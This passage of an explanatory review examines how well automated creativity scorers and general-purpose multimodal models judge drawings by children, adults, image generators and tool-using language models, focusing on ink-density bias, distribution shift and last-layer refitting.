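Some of the contrast may also come from how the researchers obtained their measures. One of the two experts who rated creativity also rated how well each drawing used the fragment, and people who like a drawing tend to rate everything about it highly. An expert also decided which drawings were hard to interpret. Ink density came directly from the pixels. It's not too surprising that measures from experts predicted experts' ratings, or that a pixel count predicted the output of a network whose only input is pixels.

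Ink probably explains part of the generator's advantage, and other visual features that the networks learned to reward probably explain the rest. The generator's drawings had the most ink, then the children's, then the adults', and the scorers' averages followed the same order. But the regression gives each group its own baseline, which absorbs differences between the groups' average scores, so the weights mostly describe variation within groups. If the weight of 0.44 also applied between groups, the generator's drawings would need about two standard deviations more ink than the adults' for ink alone to explain the gap in their scores, which would be a very large difference.

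Nath and colleagues also point out that the experts' three favourite drawings and the scorers' three favourites never overlapped in any group. This is weaker evidence against the scorers than it seems, because with a correlation of 0.66 and 444 drawings, two top threes would have no drawing in common about half the time. Averaging two ratings on a five-point scale also produces many ties, so other drawings may have scored as high as the experts' top three.

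### Did training on adults cause the gap?

The results for children give Nath and colleagues' explanation little support, even if the scorers did learn only from adults, which is unconfirmed. If unfamiliarity with children's drawings made the scorers much less accurate, the effect should be clearest in the youngest group, aged 4 to 6. The correlation for that group was 0.10 lower than for adults, which may not be a real difference, and the group's average score was only slightly too high.

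The scorers' errors on the generator's drawings seem better explained by training on people's drawings than by training on adults' drawings in particular. Children and adults nearly always built the fragment into their drawings, but the generator did so only about half the time, even after the researchers threw out the images they considered invalid. If the training drawings were like the people's drawings in this study, almost none of them ignored the fragment, so the scorers had no chance to learn to give such drawings lower scores, even if the original raters would have done so. Adding rated drawings from image generators to the training data might fix this, but adding children's drawings wouldn't.

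Another complication is that the scorers learned to predict undergraduates' ratings, but Nath and colleagues tested them against experts' ratings. AuDrA's correlation was 0.65 on one of the sets that Patterson and colleagues had given to new raters, almost the same as the 0.66 for adults here. So the change of raters alone may explain the adult figure. A difference in standards would affect all the groups, though not necessarily equally. If experts care more than students do about using the fragment, that would hardly affect the results for people's drawings but would make the generator's much worse.

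The experts may also have been biased. Nath and colleagues describe no attempt to hide which drawings came from a machine, and the generator's connected masses of ink and straight lines may have given it away anyway. They interpret their results as showing that experts were biased towards human work and automated models towards AI work. They could be right about the experts. If the experts recognised machine drawings and marked them down for that reason, their bias accounts for some of the 1.4 standard deviations.

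The second half is less convincing, because AuDrA and Ocsai-D are image networks trained on people's drawings and are not obviously related to DALL-E 2. They give higher scores to drawings with more ink, which is a simpler explanation and would favour anyone who used a lot of it.

It would help separate these explanations to compare the experts' ratings of adults' drawings with their ratings of only the generated drawings that use the fragment. If the experts rated both about as highly, they were probably objecting to the missing fragment in the other generated drawings. If they still rated the generated drawings much lower, prejudice or some other weakness in the drawings would be more likely. Nath and colleagues have made their data and scripts public, so this would take little new work.

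### Other reasons the children's figures might be off

The children drew with pencil on paper and the adults drew on a screen. Barbot cites studies in which moving creativity tests onto computers did not harm people's performance, but a scorer's ratings could still be affected by the difference between pencil and digital lines.

Nath and colleagues did a lot to remove that difference. They resized the drawings, converted every grey to black or white, removed stray pencil spots, and thickened the children's and the generator's lines to match the adults'. Afterwards they found no significant difference in line thickness, which is fairly reassuring with more than a thousand drawings. But the processing could have damaged the drawings in other ways. Light shading may have disappeared or become a solid block, and removing pencil spots could also have removed a small eye.

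The paper doesn't specify whether the experts rated the original drawings or the cleaned ones. If they rated the originals, some of their disagreement with the scorers about the children's drawings could come from the cleaning.

Children could turn the paper upside down, and they did so in about 30% of their drawings. One fragment looked like an upside-down house, and children flipped it 60% of the time, often to draw a house. That implies a rate of about 15% for the other two fragments. Nath and colleagues aligned the fragments' size and position across all the drawings, but they don't explain which way up they fed the flipped ones to the scorers. Either the fragment or the picture would have been upside down, and the training data probably contained few examples of that. Recalculating the correlation without the flipped drawings would show whether this matters.

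The adults' figure could also be too high. Their drawings came from a platform run by Barbot, who helped develop AuDrA, and some of them could have been among the drawings used to train it. Nath and colleagues don't report checking for this. Any overlap would make the children's results look worse by comparison.

All of these problems concern a difference that was already small. Correcting them could eliminate the difference, or could show that the scorers do worse on children's drawings than they seem to. The generator's drawings went through some of the same cleaning, but only a very unusual cleaning error could move a group from last place to first.

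### What else is known about children

No later study appears to have tested AuDrA or Ocsai-D against human ratings of children's drawings. Panfilova and colleagues trained a scorer for a different drawing test partly on children's work, but they report its accuracy only for all ages combined. Research on how children draw suggests where a scorer is likely to make errors.

Stanford University's *Children's drawing and drawing recognition abilities change throughout childhood* describes a study in which Bria Long and colleagues collected about 37,000 drawings by children aged 2 to 10 at a museum kiosk. The children had 30 seconds to draw a named object, such as a tiger, with a fingertip. A machine-learning system recognised older children's drawings more easily, and better motor control explained only part of the improvement. Some unrecognisable drawings still carried information. For example,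 a drawing might clearly show an animal but not which animal it was.

Nath and colleagues' experts penalised drawings that were hard to interpret, but the scorers did not. If younger children's drawings are harder to recognise, scorers of this kind should rate them too generously, which matches the direction of the small error in the table. The effect may be modest, though, because hard-to-interpret drawings were only about nine percentage points more common among the children than among the adults. With a penalty of 0.77 standard deviations each, the extra ones would lower the children's average by only about 0.07. The youngest children probably drew more than their share of them, but their gap was much larger, at 0.3.

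It's also unclear whether the experts or the scorers are fairer here. A child who draws an inventive machine has still had the idea, even if nobody can recognise the drawing. AuDrA's original raters could read a label explaining each drawing, but Nath and colleagues mention no labels for their experts. With labels, the experts might have rated the youngest children's drawings more generously, and the gap might have shrunk or even reversed.

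Children under 4 would be a harder test. In *Quantifying developmental and individual differences in spontaneous drawing completion among children*, Philippsen, Tsuji and Nagai (2022) studied 104 children aged 2 to 8 at a science museum in Tokyo. The children drew freely on a tablet that showed part of a face, a person, a house or a car. Adults who viewed the drawings judged that older children scribbled less and completed the picture more often. The researchers also ran the drawings through an image-recognition network and found that older children adapted to the starting picture in a more adult-like way.

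Their study didn't measure creativity, but it is relevant to both properties on which experts and scorers differed. Scribbles use a lot of ink, and very young children often take little notice of the starting picture. In that respect a two-year-old's drawing resembles DALL-E 2's, and a scorer that rewards ink and ignores the starting picture may overrate both. Nath and colleagues' youngest children were 4, so their mild results are a poor guide to how scorers would rate toddlers' drawings.

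### A study with the opposite result

In the conference abstract *Image-generation models exhibited higher perceptual similarity but lower originality compared to humans*, Liu, Kay and colleagues (2025) also used AuDrA to compare people with image generators. They report on more than 6,000 responses to the incomplete-shapes task from people, Stable Diffusion and a version of DALL-E, with both generators set up to imitate line drawings. AuDrA consistently gave the people's drawings higher scores.

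That is the opposite of what the scorers did in Nath and colleagues' study, and it matches what the experts did. But Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the machine drawings to check AuDrA's scores against, so the match doesn't show that AuDrA works.

If AuDrA overrated the generators in their study by as much as the two scorers overrated DALL-E 2, human raters would have put the machine drawings even further below the people's than AuDrA did. If the generators instead produced sparse drawings and AuDrA scored them lower for lack of ink, raters might have seen no difference between the machines' drawings and the people's, or even preferred the machines'. The published result would be the same in both cases, and the ratings that Patterson and colleagues used to validate AuDrA don't help to choose between them, because all of those drawings came from people.

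The two studies may not conflict. They used different generators and prompts, and Liu and colleagues found that their generators' output was sensitive to the settings. A scorer that depends heavily on ink could rate machines above people in one study and below them in another simply because different settings made the drawings more or less dense. Nath and colleagues also averaged AuDrA with Ocsai-D, so AuDrA alone may have favoured the generator by more or less than their figures suggest. The abstract gives no figures for ink, so we can't use it to check whether ink is a plausible explanation.

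Liu and colleagues' other main finding, that the machine drawings were more alike than the people's, doesn't have this weakness because it relies on standard measures of image similarity and not on a model of creativity. Nath and colleagues found something similar when an expert sorted the drawings in their own study by subject. The adults' drawings covered nearly half of the 253 subjects in the whole collection, and the generator's covered about 18%.

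Checking AuDrA's result would have taken fairly little work. If ratings varied as much as in Nath and colleagues' study, a panel that rated 100 drawings by people and 100 by a generator, mixed together and unlabelled, could have estimated the average difference to within about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would have been precise enough to detect a gap like the one in their study, where DALL-E 2's drawings were 0.13 below the adults' on the experts' version of that scale.

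## Drawings made by language models using tools

In September 2026, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender published PainterBench, a drawing test for language models. Unlike Liu and colleagues' study, it includes human ratings of the machine drawings that AuDrA scored. AuDrA got the average difference between people and machines about right but ranked the wrong model first. A newer scorer did much better after the researchers refitted its last layer on rated machine drawings, and it did almost as well on drawings by models left out of the refit.

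### How the models drew, and who rated the drawings

DALL-E 2 produces a whole picture at once, whereas the 14 models in PainterBench, which are language models that also accept images, drew step by step with software tools. Each model started with a 400-by-400-pixel canvas containing a black shape, and was told to build the shape into the most original drawing it could think of. In every round, the model called a tool, such as one that draws lines or circles at given coordinates, and then received a picture of the canvas. It could erase or undo its own marks but not the starting shape, and it decided when to stop. All strokes had the same width, to match AuDrA's training drawings, so line thickness can't explain AuDrA's errors.

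Each model drew five times from each of 30 starting shapes, making 2,100 drawings, and the researchers added 300 by people for comparison. Twelve crowdworkers rated every drawing from 1 to 5 for creativity and again for recognisability. Their instructions referred to "the artist" and did not mention that machines had made some of the drawings. This matters because Nath and colleagues' experts may have recognised DALL-E 2's drawings and marked them down for that reason. Crowdworkers might still guess that a machine made a drawing, but nothing in the task suggested it.

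The researchers settled on twelve raters with the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability of a single rating, ρ₁:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

In a pilot with 30 drawings, the estimated reliability of a single creativity rating (ρ₁) was 0.33, so the average of twelve ratings should have a reliability of about 0.85. Even a perfect scorer would then correlate only about 0.92 with that average. If ρ₁ is 0.21, the pilot's lower confidence bound, those figures fall to 0.76 and 0.87.

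### Three scorers on the same drawings

The researchers trained their own scorer, ViDrA, on the same 11,075 drawings and student ratings that Patterson and colleagues used to train AuDrA, but ViDrA uses features from a newer image network. ViDrA-adapted is the same scorer with a new final layer. The researchers split the machine drawings at random, fitted this layer to the crowd's ratings of 70% of them, and kept 20% for testing.

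| Scorer | Correlation with raters, machine drawings | Rank correlation with ink, people's drawings | Rank correlation with ink, machine drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuDrA | 0.61 (rank) | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| ViDrA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| ViDrA-adapted | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

These figures come from the validation table in PainterBench's appendix; the paper's abstract gives 0.85 for ViDrA-adapted. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises AuDrA's correlation from 0.61 to about 0.66 and ViDrA's from 0.75 to about 0.81. AuDrA's 0.66 is still well below the corrected 0.84 it reached on held-out drawings by people. Comparing a rank correlation with a Pearson correlation is a little rough, but ViDrA seems to have avoided much of AuDrA's failure without being trained on any machine drawings. Since both scorers were trained on the same drawings and ratings, part of the problem must lie in AuDrA's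 network rather than its data.

On machine drawings, AuDrA's scores correlated much more strongly with the amount of ink (0.86) than with the raters' scores. Nath and colleagues had already found that automated scores depended largely on the amount of ink, and *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) reports signs of a similar bias towards elaborate answers when language models score written ideas. People also tend to prefer drawings with more ink, so a high correlation with ink doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong. But ViDrA-adapted agreed with the raters far better than AuDrA did, and its scores followed ink less closely, so scoring these drawings well evidently doesn't require such a strong correlation with ink.

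### Why AuDrA put Claude Opus 5 first

The table gives each model's average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, in the raters' order. Ink is measured relative to the average drawing by a person.

| Who drew | Raters | AuDrA | ViDrA | ViDrA-adapted | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.39 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.78 | +98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 | +137% |
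| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +85% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | +123% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.62 | +130% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +58% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 | +20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.57 | +268% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.56 | +83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.53 | +23% |
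| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.43 | −19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.39 | −2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.39 | +23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.36 | −45% |

AuDrA ranked Claude Opus 5 first, while raters ranked it eighth. AuDrA ranked GPT-6 Astra, the raters' clear favourite, third. Opus 5's drawings had nearly four times as much ink as people's. The model usually drew its main figure within the first quarter of its rounds and spent the rest filling the background with hatching and repeated strokes. In one drawing, it finished a nesting bird early, then added rain for about 120 more rounds, until the rain crowded the bird.

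Among Opus 5's own drawings, people gave those with more added ink slightly lower creativity ratings (a correlation of −0.21) and much lower recognisability ratings (−0.48). This is concept shift, since drawings made by people tend to get higher ratings when they have more ink.

Pooling the models obscures the difference between people's and machines' drawings in how ink relates to rated creativity. Across all the machine drawings, ink correlated at 0.40 with rated creativity, almost the same as the 0.37 for people's drawings. The pooled correlation is positive partly because models that drew more also tended to draw better, which doesn't mean that a given model's busier drawings were better than its plainer ones.

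AuDrA's ranking of the 14 models, based on the averages in the table, has a correlation of 0.80 with the raters' ranking and 0.93 with the ranking by ink. Ranking the models by inked pixels alone gives a correlation of 0.73 with the raters, only slightly lower than AuDrA's. Without Opus 5, AuDrA's correlation with the raters rises to 0.91, so a benchmark that happened not to include a model with this habit would have made AuDrA look trustworthy.

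ViDrA put GPT-6 Astra first but still ranked Opus 5 fourth. This casts some doubt on a side experiment in PainterBench, which used ViDrA's scores to test whether a model draws better when it can see the canvas. The average score rose from 0.77 to 0.84 with the canvas in view, but the model may just have drawn more. PainterBench also collected human ratings for those drawings, so it would be easy to repeat the comparison with them.

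### Errors that cancel in the average

AuDrA's scores for the 14 models average 0.62, which is 0.13 above its average for people's drawings. The raters' averages are 0.56 for the models and 0.41 for people, a gap of 0.15. On this comparison AuDrA looks accurate. (Its higher average for people's drawings means little by itself, because it learned from different raters' rescaled ratings.)

The agreement comes from large errors in opposite directions. AuDrA scored Opus 5's drawings 0.28 above people's, while the raters scored them 0.15 above. It scored GPT-6 Astra's drawings 0.20 above people's, while the raters scored them 0.40 above. Predicted scores usually fall closer to the middle than real ratings do, which probably explains some of Astra's shortfall, but it can't explain why AuDrA ranked first a model from the lower half of the raters' ranking.

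The agreement between AuDrA and the raters depended on which models PainterBench included. With only the raters' three favourite models, the gap between machines and people would have been 0.19 in AuDrA's scores and 0.32 in the raters'. ViDrA ranked the models more accurately than AuDrA did, with a correlation of 0.91 with the raters' order, although its gap across all the models, 0.18, was slightly further from the raters' than AuDrA's was.

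AuDrA and Ocsai-D together had also scored DALL-E 2's drawings above people's, but experts disagreed with that result, whereas PainterBench's raters agreed with AuDrA that the machines did better than people. A scorer that gives higher scores to drawings with more ink will favour most machines that draw densely, and its scores will look right whenever those machines also draw well, so the agreement in PainterBench does not show that AuDrA has learned to judge machines' drawings.

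### Distance as a warning

Ratings take time to collect, so it would be useful to know from the drawings alone that a scorer was on unfamiliar ground. PainterBench includes a measure of this. The researchers passed every drawing through DINOv2, an image network that learned from unlabelled pictures, which turns each drawing x into a list of numbers φ(x). They then found the ten human drawings n₁ to n₁₀ with the most similar lists and took the average cosine distance to them:

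$$D(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(n_j))\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so identical drawings have a distance of zero. To measure how far apart human drawings normally are, the researchers calculated the same quantity for each human drawing, leaving that drawing out of the collection. They then expressed each model's average distance as a number of standard deviations above the human median. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was the closest, at 1.9 standard deviations, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash were the furthest, at 4.3.

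The idea resembles an established test for unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) flags an item when the distance to its k-th nearest training item exceeds a threshold. That test measures distance in the features of the model being checked, but PainterBench uses DINOv2's features, which AuDrA doesn't share. So a drawing could be far from human work by PainterBench's measure because of something that doesn't affect AuDrA's score.

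Distance from the training data, even when measured in a model's own features, can be a poor guide to the model's accuracy. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to classify simulated radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy random noise added during training. They then tested four of the networks on simulated images without the noise. A nearest-neighbour test on the networks' features flagged between 48% and 92% of these images as outliers, depending on the network, but the networks still classified them well. On real radar images, the test flagged only 16% to 32%, but the networks were less accurate.

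Distance predicts AuDrA's error somewhat better in PainterBench. The error for a model is the difference between the model-human gap in AuDrA's scores and the same gap in the raters' scores. Across the 14 models, the size of this error has a correlation of about 0.5 with distance, which is suggestive but could easily be chance with so few models. Distance doesn't predict the direction of the error. AuDrA scored Opus 5 (distance 3.9) too high and GPT-6 Astra (3.5) too low, while its error for Mistral Large 3 (3.4) was only 0.01. A large distance is a good reason to collect ratings, but it can't replace them or show how to correct a score.

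### Refitting the last layer

A final layer of the usual kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

$$\hat{y}(x) = w^{\top}\phi(x) + b$$

Here φ(x) is the set of features that the scorer's network extracts from the drawing. Refitting changes only the weights w and the constant b. Changing w can reduce the influence of features related to ink and increase that of others, and changing b can correct scores that are all too high or too low by the same amount, but neither can add a feature that the network doesn't extract. *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings (2023)* summarises earlier work suggesting that refitting is often enough, because networks trained on one kind of data already extract features that are useful for another and mainly weight them badly. ViDrA-adapted's success is consistent with this explanation.

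The researchers paid workers $13.50 an hour, and the median worker took 3 minutes and 21 seconds to rate a batch of 30 drawings. At that pace and wage, twelve ratings of each of the roughly 1,470 drawings used for the refit would cost only about $450. *ELIQ* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable gain for a scorer of AI-generated images that had learned without human ratings. Refitting one linear layer on 20% of the human ratings in each of three collections raised the scorer's rank correlations from 0.77–0.80 to 0.84–0.88.

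A random split could make ViDrA-adapted look better than it is, though, because the models often reuse subjects and title words. GPT-5.6 Luna put the word "cosmic" in the titles of 92 of its 150 drawings, Mistral Large 3 drew a robot 75 times, and GPT-6 Astra drew 36 snails. With a random split, the scorer is trained on some of Astra's snails and tested on others, much as Saeb and colleagues' classifier was trained and tested on data from the same people.

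Leave-one-model-out testing removes that advantage. For each of the 14 models in turn, the researchers fitted the final layer to ratings of the other 13 models' drawings, then scored the 150 drawings by the model they had left out. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the raters', only slightly lower than with the random split. Ranking the models by score gave almost the same order as the raters' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.99. With 14 models, a correlation that high allows only two or three swaps between neighbours.

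Such a small drop is unusual for this kind of test. *UniGADD* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images by leaving out one image generator at a time. Every method was less accurate on generators it hadn't seen, and the best reached about 86%. A plausible reason is that a detector can rely on marks specific to each generator, while the features that make a drawing seem creative to crowdworkers are largely the same whichever model drew it.

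Leaving one model out of training can still leave a close relative in. When ViDrA-adapted scored Gemini 3.7 Flash, it had been trained on drawings by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were about as far from the human collection and got a similar average rating. Leaving out all of a developer's models together would be a stricter test. All 30 starting shapes also appear in both the training and the test drawings, so the result doesn't show how accurately the scorer would rate drawings that start from a new shape.

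The correlation of 0.83 also depends heavily on differences between models. From the averages and standard deviations in PainterBench's main table, about 57% of the variance in the creativity ratings of machine drawings lies between models. A "scorer" that gave every drawing its model's average rating, without using the drawing at all, would therefore have a correlation of 0.76 with the raters. ViDrA's original 0.75 is no better than that. If a scorer gets every model's average right and has a correlation of $r_w$ with the raters among drawings by the same model, its overall correlation r satisfies

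$$r^2 = 0.57 + 0.43\,r_w^2$$

ViDrA-adapted's 0.84 on the random split then implies an $r_w$ of about 0.56, or roughly 0.7 after correcting for noise in the ratings. So the refitted scorer is very good at ranking these models by their averages over 150 drawings, but a researcher using it to pick a model's best drawing should expect many mistakes.

### What the refit leaves open

The refit changed both the drawings and the raters. ViDrA was originally trained on undergraduates' ratings, while its new final layer was trained on crowdworkers' ratings. Some of the rise from 0.75 to 0.84 may therefore come from fitting the crowdworkers' preferences, which would have helped with human drawings too. Comparing ViDrA's scores with the crowdworkers' ratings of the 300 human drawings would help separate the effect of changing raters from that of changing drawings. If ViDrA agreed with the crowdworkers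 much better on human drawings than on machine drawings, the switch to machine drawings would be the main problem.

ViDrA-adapted may also still rely too much on ink. Its scores for machine drawings have a 0.64 correlation with the amount of ink. Some correlation is legitimate, but it's unclear how much. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), which studied medical images, that refitting a model's last layer can improve results for the groups on which it performs worst but leaves it susceptible to misleading cues. One could test for this by adding rain or hatching to finished drawings and checking whether the scores rise when people's ratings don't.

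Other changes in who made the drawings may need a different repair. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best layers to refit depend on what has changed. For corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, refitting only the first few layers worked best. If a scorer did badly on children's pencil drawings because of smudges and faint lines, giving it a new final layer might not help much.

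Agreement with one group of raters also doesn't guarantee agreement with another. Mutter and Hübner (2024), in *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, had people with different levels of experience rate 55 pictures composed from simple elements on a computer. The creativity ratings of the self-described artists and designers were unrelated to those of the two least experienced groups (correlations of −0.17 and −0.15). The artists and designers also gave much lower ratings, averaging 28 out of 100 compared with 41 and 44. They agreed with one another moderately well, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference.

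This could matter a lot for PainterBench's ranking. On average, the crowd rated the machine drawings as more creative than people's but less recognisable, and GPT-5.6 Luna came fifth for creativity with some of the least recognisable drawings in the set. Nath and colleagues' experts heavily penalised drawings they couldn't interpret. A panel like theirs might move Luna well down the list, and ViDrA-adapted, which learned the crowd's preferences, would then score Luna too high by that panel's standard.

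Drawings by future models are the hardest to score correctly. All 14 models were available when the researchers ran the test, so leaving one out only shows how well the scorer works on an unfamiliar model from the same period. Li and colleagues argue that human ratings of AI-generated images go out of date as generators improve, because old faults disappear, new ones appear, and the same rating comes to mean a different level of quality. A later model might fill the canvas in a new way that ViDrA-adapted scores highly and people don't, as Opus 5 did with AuDrA.

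A small sample of new ratings would catch a large error of that kind. Drawings by the same model typically differ in rated creativity by about 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1, so 30 drawings with twelve ratings each would give a new model's average to within about 0.04. The ratings would cost roughly $9 in wages. The uncertainty would be larger if the same twelve people rated all 30 drawings, since they might be unusually harsh or generous. Splitting the drawings into several batches, mixed with drawings that other workers have already rated, would reduce that problem.

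## General-purpose models judging human and machine pictures

AuDrA and ViDrA were trained on thousands of rated drawings, but a general-purpose language model that accepts images can rate a picture from only a short instruction. Researchers call this zero-shot scoring. Because such a model isn't fitted to one group's rated drawings, it might avoid the errors that fitted scorers make on new producers. In studies so far, the best models rank both people's and machines' pictures fairly well. Their average scores are less trustworthy, and it's often unclear whether the producer or something else about the pictures causes the error.

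General-purpose models may have an advantage partly because they encode a lot of information about the world. How novel a picture seems depends on what people normally see, which can't be determined from its pixels alone. Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam (2026), in *Estimating Image Creativity*, had 11 people rate the novelty of 45 images from the web. Networks fitted to those ratings were right only 25% to 65% of the time. OpenAI's o3, prompted with the reasons raters had given for their scores, produced accurate estimates. But 45 images are far too few to train a network properly, even after the researchers rotated them to make 1,800, so the comparison mainly shows that a prompted model can estimate novelty without task-specific training.

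### Six models and two collections of pictures

Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, had six models rate the pictures in two collections from 1 to 5. One contained 992 images that DALL-E 3 had made from short sets of words written by participants. Three trained raters had also scored each image. The other contained 1,500 sketches by people, 500 for each of three starting shapes. The sketches and the students' ratings of them came from AuDrA's main dataset.

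| | Generated images | Sketches | Sketches, range across shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.59 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.36–0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.26–0.34 |
| Edge density | 0.17 | 0.64 | – |

The numbers are correlations with the human ratings. Edge density is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply, a rough measure of how much a picture contains.

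Gemini's two identical figures probably hide a difference, because the ratings of the generated images were noisier. Their reliability was 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the students' ratings of AuDrA's test drawings. Correcting for noise raises Gemini's correlation to 0.84 on the generated images and only 0.72 on the sketches. (This assumes that 0.66 describes the average of the three raters. If it describes a single rater, the first figure is about 0.74 and the difference nearly disappears.)

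Orwig and Beaty conclude that these models can match human judgments of visual creativity. This seems too generous for the sketches, because edge density alone agreed with the students better than five of the six models did. Those five therefore fail the kind of check that Patterson and colleagues applied to AuDrA using pixel count. AuDrA reached 0.80 on held-out drawings from the same dataset.

The models' ratings still contain information that edge density lacks. A partial correlation measures how well a model's ratings m follow the human ratings h among pictures with the same edge density e:

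$$r_{mh\cdot e} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{me}\,r_{he}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{me}^2)(1 - r_{he}^2)}}$$

On the generated images this barely changed the results, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.67. On the sketches it lowered Gemini's figure to 0.56 and GPT-5.4 Mini's to 0.17.

Gemini's ratings of the sketches had a correlation of about 0.47 with edge density (calculated from Gemini's figures), compared with 0.64 for the students' ratings. So Gemini doesn't seem to depend on ink as heavily as AuDrA does. A formula that combined Gemini's rating with edge density would reach about 0.77 on these sketches, close to AuDrA. But a formula fitted to people's drawings would reward busy pictures, so it could repeat AuDrA's error with machines that fill the canvas.

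### Higher than people on one set, lower on the other

All six models rated the generated images higher than the human raters did, and the sketches lower.

| | Human mean | Models' means | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 2.39 | 2.67 to 3.63 | +0.28 to +1.24 |
| Sketches | 2.95 | 1.79 to 2.19 | −1.16 to −0.76 |

The ratings, taken at face value, show that people scored the sketches about half a point higher than the generated images, while every model scored the generated images at least half a point higher than the sketches. The usual tendency to rate toward the middle of the scale doesn't explain this, since the models' average score for the sketches was farther from the middle than people's.

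The size of the gap for sketches is doubtful, though, because the 2.95 average depends partly on how Orwig and Beaty scaled the scores. They took a statistical estimate of each sketch's creativity, which has no natural zero point, and rescaled it to run from 1 to 5. In *PainterBench*, crowdworkers rated 300 of the human drawings collected for AuDrA, and the plain average was 2.39. Compared with that average, the models scored the sketches only 0.20 to 0.60 too low. The comparison is rough, because the raters were different people and a third of the 300 drawings came from the task that starts with a recognisable object. It suggests that the models were harsher than people, but by perhaps half as much as the table implies.

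Even a precise measurement of the reversal wouldn't show that the models favour machine-made pictures, because the two collections differ in many other ways. DALL-E 3's images are polished pictures, while the sketches are a few black lines drawn around a fragment. Three trained raters scored the DALL-E 3 images and fifty students scored the sketches, on scales that aren't equivalent. The students also saw the sketches' labels, which the models didn't. People wrote the text used to generate the DALL-E 3 images, so some of the ideas in the "machine" set are human.

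The prompts differed too. One described the pictures as AI-generated and asked for a rating in a couple of lines. The other described the drawings as the work of various people, not necessarily artists, and asked the model to focus on originality and ignore artistic quality. So the models had information about who made the pictures before seeing any of them. Orwig and Beaty acknowledge that differences in stimuli, instructions and scoring make the two sets hard to compare.

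They suggest that the models penalise simple drawings, and they connect this with evidence that language models prefer their own output. Simplicity seems the likelier cause, because none of the six models made the images and five come from companies other than OpenAI, which made DALL-E 3. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) documents self-preference in models that accept images, but for captions the models wrote. For example, DeepSeek-VL2 gave its own caption 0.94 even though the caption mistook a bow for a blowgun. For written ideas, *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* found that an apparent preference for machine-written ideas disappeared once the analysis accounted for how elaborate the ideas were.

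PainterBench's drawings would allow a much cleaner test, since the human and machine drawings share a style, a task and a pool of raters. Running Gemini or Kimi on those 2,400 drawings with a single neutral prompt would show whether the level of the scores still depends on who or what made the drawing. Because several Gemini and GPT models made some of the drawings, it would also show whether a judge favours drawings by models from its own family.

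### What written reasoning adds

Three of the six models can write out their reasoning before rating, but doing so didn't improve their agreement with people. The correlations for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5v Turbo changed by less than 0.02 on either collection, and those for Qwen 3.6 Plus fell by about 0.07 on both.

The models' written reasoning may help explain the reversal. Orwig and Beaty had three other language models sort its 562,053 sentences by topic. Comments on visual quality made up 12% of the sentences about generated images and 3% of those about sketches. Ratings tended to be higher relative to people's when more of the reasoning was about quality, especially for the generated images, and lower when more of it was about originality. This fits the idea that polish raises the scores. However, only the sketch prompt asked the models to disregard artistic quality, so the lower share for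 sketches may just reflect that instruction.

It's also unclear whether the reasoning produces the rating. A text-only model guessed the ratings from the reasoning with all digits removed, and its guesses correlated at 0.82 with the actual ratings. Orwig and Beaty treat this as evidence that the reasoning wasn't made up to fit ratings the models had already reached. I don't think it is, because reasoning made up to fit a rating would also help a model guess that rating.

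Misreading a sketch's subject made surprisingly little difference to how closely the models' rankings matched people's. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.49 when their reasoning named the right subject and 0.43 when it named the wrong one. The correlation was 0.55 for the 82 sketches whose subject people couldn't agree on, but with so few drawings the difference could easily be chance. These correlations can't show whether the models scored hard-to-read sketches too high as a group, which matters because Nath and colleagues' experts marked such drawings down heavily.

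### The same task for artists, non-artists and an image generator

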